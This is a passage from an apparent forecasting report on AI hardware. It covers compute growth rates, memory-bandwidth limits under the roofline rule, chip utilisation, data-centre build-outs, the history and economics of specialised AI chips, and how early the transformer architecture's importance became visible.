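Epoch's sales database gives a growth rate for global capacity of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, while its October 2026 analysis gives 2.5 times. The first figure is described as growth in "total available computing capacity", but *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, published by Feedbagel, quotes Epoch as saying that it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Both figures are therefore growth rates of sales. They differ mainly because the first period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

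Growth in the installed stock slows later than growth in sales because the stock adds up past sales. In a simplified example, the world buys 1 unit of computing in the first year and 6 in the second, and sales then grow 2.5 times a year, to 15 and 37.5. The stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. Sales growth drops from 6 times to 2.5 in the third year, but the stock still grows 3.1 times that year and 2.7 times in the fourth, and its growth rate approaches 2.5 only gradually. The actual stock tripled in 2025, by Epoch's estimate, while sales grew more slowly.

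Retired chips have little effect on the total stock while growth is this fast. In the example, purchases from the last two years make up 88% of the stock. Epoch AI notes that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the actual stock even if chips lasted forever.

Sales therefore give an earlier warning than the stock. If sales in the example stopped growing after the fourth year, the stock would still rise by 63% in the fifth. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A single quarter can also make growth look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing capacity of the TPUs shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, although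 the number of chips rose only about 65%.

Growth in computing power depends partly on rising spending. If the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending must grow by roughly 68% a year. Spending can't grow that fast indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 analysis in which the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

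### The roofline rule

All the capacity figures above add up peak speeds, but a chip can only do arithmetic on data it has already fetched. An ordinary GPU's processor has too little memory on it to hold a large model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they are stored in separate memory chips beside it. Some specialised designs avoid external memory.

Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack several memory chips and connect the stack to the processor through a very wide set of wires, so it can deliver a lot of data at once. HBM costs more than the memory in ordinary graphics cards. When Nvidia adopted it for data-centre GPUs in 2016, the highest memory bandwidth in that product line more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

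The roofline rule shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip on a particular job:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does with each byte it fetches. On a graph, attainable speed rises with operations per byte and then levels off at the hardware's peak, like the outline of a roof.

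Nvidia's B300, for example, has a peak speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and moves about 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) of data per second. It can reach its peak only if a program does about 560 operations with each byte. Now take a language model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token takes one pass through the model, in which the chip reads all 70 GB and does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For a single user, the memory allows at most

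8,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per pass ≈ 114 passes per second.

If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could make about 32,000 passes. It therefore runs at less than 0.4% of its peak arithmetic speed, and doubling that peak would not make the model write any faster. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double the limit to 229 passes, if the model still worked well enough.

Serving many users together makes much better use of the chip, because it can read the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, each still gets up to 114 tokens per second, and the total rises to 11,400. The chip reaches its peak speed at about 281 users. With twice as many, the total stays at about 32,000 tokens per second and each user gets only 57.

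Sharing the chip also lowers the cost per token. Assuming the chip costs $4 an hour, a million tokens would cost almost $10 with one user and about 10 cents with 100. A firm comparing a machine with an employee could get either figure for the same hardware, depending on how many users shared it.

These figures leave out the memory that each conversation needs. The model stores some numbers for every token so that attention can refer back to earlier text, and users' conversations can't normally share these numbers as they share the parameters. A 10,000-token conversation might take 1.6 GB in a typical model of this size. With 100 such users, each pass reads 70 GB of parameters and 160 GB of stored conversations, so each user gets about 35 tokens per second instead of 114. The B300 has 270 GB of memory, enough for the model and 125 of these conversations, so it would run out of space long before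 it had enough users to reach its peak speed.

Training and reading a prompt both process many tokens in parallel, so peak speed matters much more for them than for writing answers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes how operators run prompt reading and answer writing on separate groups of GPUs, because reading needs arithmetic and writing needs bandwidth.

The total number of parameters can also mislead a forecaster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report up to 500 tokens per second per user on one server of Nvidia B200 chips running GLM-5, a model with 744 billion one-byte parameters. If the server has the usual eight chips, each moving 8 TB/s, it could read all the parameters at most 86 times per second. GLM-5 can generate tokens faster than that because its architecture, a mixture of experts, uses only a small part of the model for each token.

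### Is memory falling behind?

Between 2007 and 2025, peak 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, but memory bandwidth grew by only 23%. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that memory may become a bottleneck for programs that move a lot of data. Bandwidth per dollar grew by 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Hardware alone has therefore done little to make each token cheaper for a user who needs a chip to themselves. Most savings have to come from sharing chips and from storing or reading less data.

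More recent evidence gives less reason to worry about a growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. From the H100 to the B200, peak 16-bit speed and bandwidth both rose by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, faster than it estimates computing capacity has grown. Extending the long trend forward probably exaggerates the future gap, because that trend includes the arrival of Tensor Cores, which increased arithmetic speed without a matching increase in bandwidth.

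In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to replace peak speed as a measure of inference capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index is new, and its results must depend on what Epoch assumes about the work agents do. If it is roughly right, anyone counting only operations per second would have missed more than half the increase.

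### Utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. In training, this has usually been between a fifth and a half. Google reported about 46% for its PaLM model in 2022 and estimated 21% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and they tend to lose more as engineers connect more chips.

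The range is much wider in inference. Jouppi and colleagues measured six of Google's networks on the first TPU. One reached 86 trillion operations per second, or 93% of the chip's peak, because it used each parameter many times after fetching it. Another reached 3.7 trillion, or 4%. The roofline rule predicts the slower network's speed quite well. That network did 128 operations with each byte of parameters, and the memory delivered 34 GB/s, so its limit was about 4.4 trillion operations per second.

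Changes in utilisation are a smaller problem for long forecasts than one might expect from these numbers. Going from 21% to 42% in training has the same effect as doubling the hardware, which is about nine months of growth in the largest supercomputers. Utilisation can double only about once more, because it can't exceed 100%. But an estimate of what a particular job costs today could be wrong by a factor of 20 or more if it ignores utilisation.

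### Matching the measure to the forecast

The size of the largest supercomputers is probably the best of these measures for predicting when a new ability will first appear, because companies train their leading models on those machines. It also suits forecasts of AGI if AGI is defined by ability, regardless of price. World capacity is a poor substitute, since the leading laboratories don't use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and that in 2025 it grew faster than the world total.

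A forecaster who wants to predict when machines will undercut people needs the price of finished work. Price-performance is a reasonable guide to this if arithmetic is the limit, and bandwidth per dollar is better if the model mostly writes long answers for a few users. The forecaster must also allow for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. Once machines are cheaper than people, installed capacity becomes important because it limits how much work machines can do at once. A model could be cheaper than a human accountant and still not be able to replace most accountants if there were too few chips to run it.

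### How far ahead can forecasters see?

Chip companies publish their plans early. In June 2024, Nvidia announced its Rubin generation for 2026. Epoch AI reports that by October 2026 Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin chips, though it had booked no sales from them by the end of July. Nvidia had therefore predicted the right year more than two years ahead. But volume production of its Blackwell chips slipped to the end of 2024 because Nvidia had to fix a manufacturing problem.

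A new chip takes time to have much effect after it goes on sale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s and similar chips in the third quarter of 2022, 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Anyone who noticed the H100 at its release had about two years before quarterly sales reached the last of these figures. This is one of the more useful delays for a forecaster, because the chip's specifications are already public and only the quantity is uncertain.

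Orders give some indication of how many chips will be sold, usually about a year ahead. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia could foresee $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and early Rubin products through 2026. To convert such a sum into computing capacity, a forecaster has to make assumptions about prices and the mix of chips. Suppliers also can't always fill the orders. Epoch AI found that HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025. Even after chips ship, there is a delay before they are used, and some may never be deployed.

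Construction is harder to fake than an order, and satellite images can confirm it. It can also be fast. In Epoch AI's table of sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025, 280,000 H100 equivalents by October and 560,000 by the following April. In the table, which dates from June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would become the largest site in July, with 1.1 million. By November Epoch AI was calling it the world's largest AI data centre, so the forecast was right at least about which site would be largest.

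Announcements made before construction are much weaker evidence, and nobody seems to have checked systematically how accurate they are. The June table lists eight sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Only the one in Abilene, Texas, had any capacity at its latest recorded date. Crusoe, the company building Abilene, said in March 2025 that the second phase would have power by mid-2026, but Epoch expected the site to reach its planned 1 million H100 equivalents only in November. A delay of a few months is small for a project of this size, but it is more than half the time the record for the largest site takes to double.

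Some announcements are closer to ambitions than plans. ForkLog's *Google Plans a Thousandfold Increase in AI Capacity* reports that Amin Vahdat, a Google vice president, told employees that capacity must double every six months, for a thousandfold increase in four to five years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take the full five years, and four years would give only a 256-fold increase. Capacity would have to quadruple every year, well above the recent worldwide growth rate.

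The projects in Epoch's table run to early 2028, when Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents. If the record kept doubling every seven months from its level in May 2026, it would reach about 5 million by then. The known plans imply a doubling time of a little over eight months. But Colossus 2 went from nothing to 280,000 equivalents in less than eight months, so a company could still start a site in 2027 that would surpass Hyperion.

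## What does a specialised chip reveal about the direction of AI?

A specialised chip reveals more about the direction of AI than a new data centre does, because its designers have to decide in advance which calculations will matter. A data centre shows that a company expects to need more computing, but little about what kind. If AI researchers move to methods that need different calculations, the chip's investors lose their money. A forecaster can therefore treat a new chip as a prediction backed by money, although several of the best-known predictions of this kind were wrong.

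### Speed in exchange for flexibility

An ordinary processor (CPU) has to run programs its designers never saw, so they build it to handle many kinds of work. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel CPU with an Nvidia GPU of the same period. The CPU does 28 calculations at once, at up to 3.5 billion clock ticks per second. The GPU runs at only 1.1 billion ticks per second but does 3,584 calculations at once, which gives it about 40 times as many calculations per second. The tradeoff is that it waits about 80 ticks for data from its nearest memory, compared with 5 to 12 for the CPU. The GPU is fast only when a program has thousands of calculations ready and can request the data well ahead.

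A job suits a specialised chip if it splits into many independent calculations, repeats them in a regular pattern, rarely needs new data from memory and tolerates rounded numbers. Neural networks mostly fit this description, since they multiply large grids of numbers in layer after layer. A language model writing for a single user fits it less well, because fetching data from memory limits its speed.

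Estimates of the gain from specialised hardware vary widely. Nvidia's own figures for ten programs that suit GPUs range from 5 times faster than a CPU, for a plasma physics program, to more than 35 times, for a neural network. Moravec thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of one built for the task. *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer design, gives a best case of up to 10,000 times for the energy used per operation, so it would be a mistake to use that figure to forecast how fast a whole program will run.

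Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialised chip at about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology, or $30 million with an older one. Programmers then have to learn to use it. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. Software has the same problem. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly built operating systems that run faster by leaving more decisions to each application, yet nobody has rewritten Linux that way, because the gain has to exceed the cost of specialising.

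### From Lisp machines to the TPU

| Machine | What its backers expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines, sold from the early 1980s | AI programmers would keep using the Lisp language and would need special computers for it | Ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough, and the market collapsed around 1987 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Very fast logical deduction would lead to machines that converse and translate | The project built fast parallel machines, but industry hardly used them |
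| Connection Machine, 1986–1994 | Thousands of simple processors would suit AI programs | Scientists used it for simulations, and its maker went bankrupt |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Fast search would beat the world chess champion | It did, but the chess chips had no other use |
| Graphics processors, before 2012 | People would pay for better graphics | They did, and researchers found that the chips also suited neural networks |
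| Google's TPU, from 2015 | Demand for running neural networks would soar | It did, and Google kept building new generations |

A Lisp machine labelled each piece of data with its type and checked the labels in hardware while doing arithmetic. Many buyers were developing expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They were betting that expert systems would keep growing and that ordinary computers would stay slow at Lisp. Both bets failed at about the same time, so it is hard to say which failure did more damage.

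The Fifth Generation project measured its progress in logical inferences per second. In the discussion Hanson opened on Moravec's paper, the researcher Włodzisław Duch used the project as a warning against Moravec's emphasis on speed. Duch wrote that the project had advertised how many inferences its machines would make, and that "not much came out of it". A faster machine could draw more conclusions from facts and rules, but somebody still had to supply those facts and rules.

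Moravec gained little from the Connection Machine because its processors were slow to pass data to one another. His program combined sensor readings into a map of the space around a robot. The machine he used had 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid, but his program needed two grids and had to line them up repeatedly. He tried half a dozen arrangements, and the communication delays always used up most of the gain. A second desktop computer would have done as well for less money. He recalled that other users had the same experience and that AI laboratories rarely used their machines.

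Using thousands of simple processors turned out to suit neural networks extremely well, but the chips that showed this came from the games industry. An observer in 1992 might reasonably have concluded that the approach was a dead end for AI.

Deep Blue's builders made a correct prediction that revealed little about AI in general. Deep Blue's chips made it about 3,000 times as fast at chess as at anything else. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who also commented on Moravec's paper, suggested replacing its 256 chess evaluators with reprogrammable chips at $20 each, or about $5,000 in all. The machine could then work on other problems, and he concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available. But a chess evaluator only scores positions on a small board with fixed rules. Nobody knew how to write an equally compact evaluator for understanding a story, so the reprogrammable chips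 would have had no such program to run.

Nvidia originally built graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, and game sales funded their development. They were hard to use for anything else until Nvidia released programming tools called CUDA in 2007. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. AlexNet's creators trained it on two gaming cards in less than a week. According to Thompson and Spanuth, every later winner up to 2017 also used a deep network on GPUs. The early sign was a new use for an existing chip, so someone watching only for new hardware would have missed it.

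Google's bet on the TPU was much safer, because the company already had the networks and could estimate how much it would use them. Thompson and Spanuth cite expert estimates that the first chip cost tens of millions of dollars, and Google's claim that the gain was equivalent to seven years of ordinary progress. Google also designed the chip for a kind of arithmetic, multiplying grids of numbers, rather than for one architecture. The six networks it measured on the first TPU included no transformers, which did not exist when engineers designed the chip. But transformers rely largely on the same arithmetic, so later TPUs could train them. The TPU's success was therefore good evidence that neural networks would last, but not evidence about which kind would.

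### Do general-purpose machines catch up first?

Moravec had seen many attempts to build cheap special computers for robot vision. He said that the hardware and its software always took about five years to become usable, "and by then the power could be had cheaper in general purpose computers". A simple formula can test when this rule should hold:

remaining advantage = k / 2^(D/T).

In this formula, k is how many times faster the special chip is than a general-purpose chip of the same price when work on the special chip begins. D is the number of years from then until people can use it, and T is the number of years general-purpose machines take to double in speed at a given price. The next table uses D = 5 and k = 10, which comes from Moravec's estimate of how much speed a machine loses by being general-purpose.

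| Doubling time (T) | Where this rate comes from | Advantage left after 5 years | Years until general machines catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 year | Moravec's figure for the late 1990s | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 years | Moravec's figure for the 1980s | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 years | GPU speed per dollar, 2007–2025 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 2.3 years | An illustrative growth rate of 35% a year | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| 3.4 years | GPU memory bandwidth, 2007–2025 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
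| 9.0 years | CPU performance per dollar, 2008–2013 | 6.8 | 30 |

If the performance of general machines doubles every T years, they catch up with a special chip that has a k-fold advantage after T × log₂(k) years, so the chip has an advantage only if it becomes usable sooner than that. At the pace of the 1980s, a tenfold advantage disappeared in the five years Moravec remembered. His rule was accurate for the machines he knew, but it depended on the rate of progress at the time and on k being no more than about ten.

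Ordinary processors have since improved more slowly. Thompson and Spanuth cite official US figures showing that processor performance per dollar grew 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Their fuller model, which includes how many chips a designer can sell, compares one specialised chip with a series of improving ordinary chips that cost the same in total. Each ordinary chip costs about $100 to produce, half of it fixed costs, and is used for four years. The specialised chip has the same $50 variable cost, plus its share of the $30 million cost of designing it.

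With 167,000 chips, that share is $180, so each specialised chip costs $230, the same as 2.3 ordinary chips, which would last about nine years. If ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over the nine years is ten times their starting speed, so a specialised chip that is ten times faster only breaks even. If ordinary chips improve by 8% a year, 27,000 specialised chips are enough to break even. For a specialised chip that is only twice as fast, the same slowdown in improvement lowers the break-even number from a million to 81,000.

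The smaller numbers look too optimistic. With only 27,000 chips, each costs as much as 11.6 ordinary ones, and the model's result then depends on the owner keeping it for 46 years, which is longer than any AI chip will stay in use. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a buyer loses less by committing to one chip when the alternatives are improving slowly.

The delay in getting a specialised chip into use can also change. Google had the TPU working in its data centres after 15 months. If general machines double in speed every two years, a tenfold speed advantage shrinks only to 6.5 times in those 15 months. Moravec's five-year figure came from small research programmes, while Google had money, engineers and itself as a guaranteed customer.

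Neither calculation allows for general chips copying features of specialised ones. Two years after the first TPU entered service, Nvidia gave its GPUs Tensor Cores, which do similar arithmetic. The GPU, a more general chip, caught up partly by becoming more specialised. Clemmensen described a related pattern in 1998. Moravec had pointed out that Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors could now do the work in software, and Clemmensen replied that special hardware had moved on to faster connections. Ordinary computers may keep taking over old tasks while harder tasks keep creating a market for new specialised chips.

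### The hardware lottery

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the processors of the time did too few calculations at once to do it well. She notes that a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later other work did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

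She fears that today's chips may be holding back other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017, group artificial neurons so that each group represents a part of an object and its position. The network then compares the groups' predictions over several rounds to work out which parts belong together. CPUs handle this process reasonably well, but it fits poorly into the large matrix multiplications that GPUs and TPUs are built for, so capsule networks run slowly on those chips.

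A slow method can disappear without anyone showing that it doesn't work. Researchers can run only small experiments with it, and the unimpressive results attract few others to the field. Chip designers then have no reason to support it. According to Thompson and Spanuth, rewriting software for a new kind of chip costs roughly $11 per line, which also discourages switching. In the published version of their paper (2021), they describe a split between "fast lane" applications, which get powerful specialised chips, and "slow lane" applications, which stay on general-purpose processors that barely improve.

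It is difficult to prove that any particular idea lost out for lack of suitable hardware. Nobody knows how well capsule networks would work on chips designed for them, and they may simply be worse. Neural networks are the convincing example because they succeeded once suitable hardware arrived. People have much less reason to remember ideas that failed even with hardware built for them, such as logic programming in the Fifth Generation project.

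Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discuss two further objections on the blog Computer Architecture Today. The first draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the long run. On this view, deep learning succeeded on its merits. The second is that a shared platform speeds up progress, because each improvement helps every researcher who uses it.

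Sutton's argument doesn't fully answer Hooker, because how well a method uses more computing depends partly on what kind of computing is growing. A method that needs irregular access to memory gains little from a chip with twice as many multipliers, so it might seem to scale badly without ever having had a fair test. The second objection is stronger, at least in the short run. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg accept that a single platform is efficient but warn that it is brittle, because one basic limitation in the dominant approach could stall progress everywhere.

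Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, to help create a market for them. The TPU shows that software can come before the chip, but Google could pay for its own chip, and a university laboratory with an unconventional idea usually can't.

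*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then improves it in several steps. This seems a poor example, because an idea can differ a great deal from the dominant one and still suit the same chips. A diffusion model works on many tokens in parallel, which GPUs do well, and in 2025 Inception Labs reported more than 1,000 tokens per second from such a model on Nvidia's H100.

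The hardware lottery, in which research ideas succeed partly because they suit the available hardware, makes specialised chips hard to interpret as a signal. Heavy investment in chips for transformers is evidence that well-informed companies expect transformers to last, but it also helps them last by making the alternatives relatively expensive. A forecaster who treats the investment and the resulting progress as independent signs is partly double-counting. Slow progress in a neglected field is also only weak evidence that the field is hopeless, since the right hardware may not exist yet.

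### Memory on the chip

Groq and Cerebras have designed chips to avoid the wait for external memory. They store a model's parameters in fast memory on the chip, beside the units that do the arithmetic. One of Groq's chips can move about 150 terabytes per second, nearly 19 times as much as Nvidia's B300. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a chip can't hold much of it.

Cerebras deals with this by making a chip out of almost an entire silicon wafer, the disc from which other manufacturers cut dozens of chips. Willison (2024) notes in *Cerebras Inference* that the chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory. The company advertised 1,800 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and Willison got 1,833 in the demonstration. A model with 70 billion parameters ran at 450 tokens per second. At two bytes per parameter, the larger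 model needs 140 gigabytes, or four chips, before counting the memory for users' conversations. GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, would need 17 chips at one byte per parameter.

These companies are betting that customers will pay for fast answers, not just cheap ones. Speed matters most for AI agents, which may write thousands of intermediate tokens before they finish a task. The bet should also hold under some changes of architecture, because any model that writes one token after another has to read its parameters repeatedly. The catch-up formula also implies that a tenfold lead in memory bandwidth should last longer than a tenfold lead in arithmetic, because memory bandwidth on GPUs grows more slowly.

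GPU makers seem to agree that the market for specialised chips is real. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. AMD has announced a joint system with Cerebras in which AMD GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras chips generate the answers. It is planned to first become available in the second half of 2026.

### Models wired into silicon

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, has taken specialisation much further. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains that Taalas chips build a model's parameters into the transistors, so they don't have to be fetched from external memory. The first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator and attributes the reported speed of 17,000 tokens per second per user to the manufacturer. For the same model, The Kaitchup's *Taalas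 HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras and 600 on Groq.

The claim held up fairly well in an outside trial. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions. When the reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot took 0.064 seconds to produce a 14-chapter outline of about a thousand tokens, but it did not write the book. The reviewer also warned that such a small model sometimes gives wrong answers. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) notes that Taalas had compressed the parameters heavily, to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits each.

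The model's age is a bigger problem than its compression. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Taalas announced the chip 19 months later. But Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* describes a design cycle of only two months from model to silicon. The two figures could both be right if most of the 19 months went into developing the basic HC1 silicon, which Taalas planned to reuse for its second model.

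With a two-month delay and a two-year doubling time, a chip loses only about 6% of its hardware advantage before it reaches customers. It can still become obsolete if customers want a better model. Suppose a chip would work for four years but its model is competitive for only one. A company that writes software with the latest model would throw the chip away after a year, so the chip would cost four times as much per year of use as it would if kept for all four. A company that sorts invoices might keep it for the full four years if the old model did the job well enough.

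A large order for such chips would therefore be unusually specific evidence about automation, because it would show that the buyer considered a particular model good enough for some kind of work and did not expect to need a better one soon. The evidence so far is less direct. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The deal shows confidence in the method, but AMD disclosed neither the price nor which models it would hardwire into the chips.

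### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate how brain cells signal. Each artificial neuron sends a pulse only when its input passes a threshold, so idle parts of the chip use very little energy. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million neurons and used only about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons.

Neural networks that run on neuromorphic chips are hard to train. The usual method relies on small changes to each parameter producing small changes in the output, but a neuron that either fires or doesn't can't respond gradually. Researchers have found ways around this, yet no leading language model runs on such hardware. The number of neurons is a poor guide to progress, just as the number of inferences per second was for the Fifth Generation project. A better sign would be a neuromorphic system that matched a transformer on useful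 work at a lower total cost, followed by orders from customers who weren't studying the chips.

### One trend line or several?

This variety makes it harder to measure AI hardware with a single number. Groq's chips add nothing to a statistic that counts only external memory bandwidth, although fast access to data is their main strength. Operations per second are also becoming less comparable. FuriosaAI, a Korean company, builds a chip whose basic operation works on larger blocks of data than the multiplications in a GPU, so one operation may represent a different amount of useful work. HC1 runs one model quickly but can't train any model, so comparing its peak speed with a GPU's wouldn't show what it contributes.

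A forecaster could instead follow each type of chip separately and ask what limits it. For Cerebras, one limit is how many wafer-sized chips its manufacturer, TSMC, can produce. For Groq, it is the cost of on-chip memory and the number of chips needed to hold a large model. For GPUs, it is often how much of their peak speed operators can use. The forecaster would then estimate what would happen to each type without its limit. Such changes don't show up in a single curve until they have affected the total.

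Faster chip design would strengthen the case for separate forecasts. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has said that moving Nvidia's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. This is only one step in designing a chip. But if AI shortened the whole design process from about 18 months to a few weeks, as Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean expects, the delay in the catch-up formula would nearly vanish and many more narrow chips would be worth building.

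GPUs still dominate, and even some of the new designs depend on them. AMD plans to sell Cerebras's and Taalas's technology alongside its GPUs. AMD (2026) said in July that its new Helios systems, which contain racks of GPUs, were in production and that leading AI companies would deploy them at gigawatt scale. This is a vendor's claim about future installations, but it involves far more hardware than a demonstration chip.

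How far specialised chips would throw off a forecast based on GPUs depends on their share of spending. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of spending goes to specialised chips that do ten times as much useful work per dollar as GPUs. Total capacity would be 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times what a forecaster would expect if all the spending went to GPUs. New capacity has been doubling about every nine months, so the forecaster would be less than five months behind. If the share rose to 30%, capacity would be 3.7 times the expected figure, and the forecaster would be about 17 months behind.

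A single trend based on GPUs and TPUs is therefore probably good enough for forecasting total capacity until about 2028, while GPUs are likely to stay dominant, but it is already misleading for how fast one user can get an answer. A separate forecast for a new type of chip can be unreliable, because there may be only two or three generations to extrapolate from. It seems sensible to keep the GPU trend as a baseline and forecast another design separately once it takes a noticeable share of spending.

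## Can an important new architecture be recognised early?

A new chip comes with a specification and a price, but a new architecture usually comes with a research paper that reports results on a few tasks, at whatever model size the researchers could afford. The transformer was introduced this way and became the basis of nearly all leading AI systems, so its first paper is a fair test of how early an attentive reader could recognise such a change.

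### From translation to everything else

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out to improve machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The best systems at the time were recurrent networks, mostly long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. These read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU can't work on the whole sentence at once.

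A transformer handles all the words together. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", the word "it" can take most of its information from "cup".

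The larger of the two transformers scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The best earlier combination of models had scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much compute. The smaller transformer also beat that combination, using less than a twentieth of its compute. But in English to French, the smaller transformer scored below several older systems that had used far more compute. The only task besides translation was parsing, which means dividing sentences into their grammatical parts. The transformer did well at it with little adjustment, but other systems scored higher.

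Vaswani and colleagues planned to try images, audio and video next. Their results did not show that a single transformer could learn many tasks, or that it would keep improving if made hundreds of times larger. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that translation was about to get better and cheaper. Hinton, a much more famous researcher, published work on capsule networks the same year, and it led to very little.

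Broader evidence came in 2018, when OpenAI and Google trained transformers on large amounts of ordinary text and then adapted them to many language tasks. Google's model, BERT, set records on eleven tasks. It was still hard to tell how much the architecture mattered, because earlier that year other researchers had got similar benefits from training LSTMs on ordinary text first.

By the end of 2020 the case was much stronger. OpenAI had published curves showing that transformers improved smoothly over a very wide range of sizes, while LSTMs fell behind on long passages. Its GPT-3 model, which was trained with more than 13,000 times the compute of the 2017 translator, could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Transformers could also classify photographs, and attention was central to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The transformer's generality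 therefore took one to three and a half years to become clear, depending on how much evidence a forecaster wanted, and even the later date was two years before ChatGPT.

### Why small tests miss large gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this slow start in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They studied which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train language models, and measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same result, the gain is 10.

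They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction relative to an LSTM, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. Improvements often overlap, so combining the gains claimed in separate papers exaggerates progress.

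They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM.

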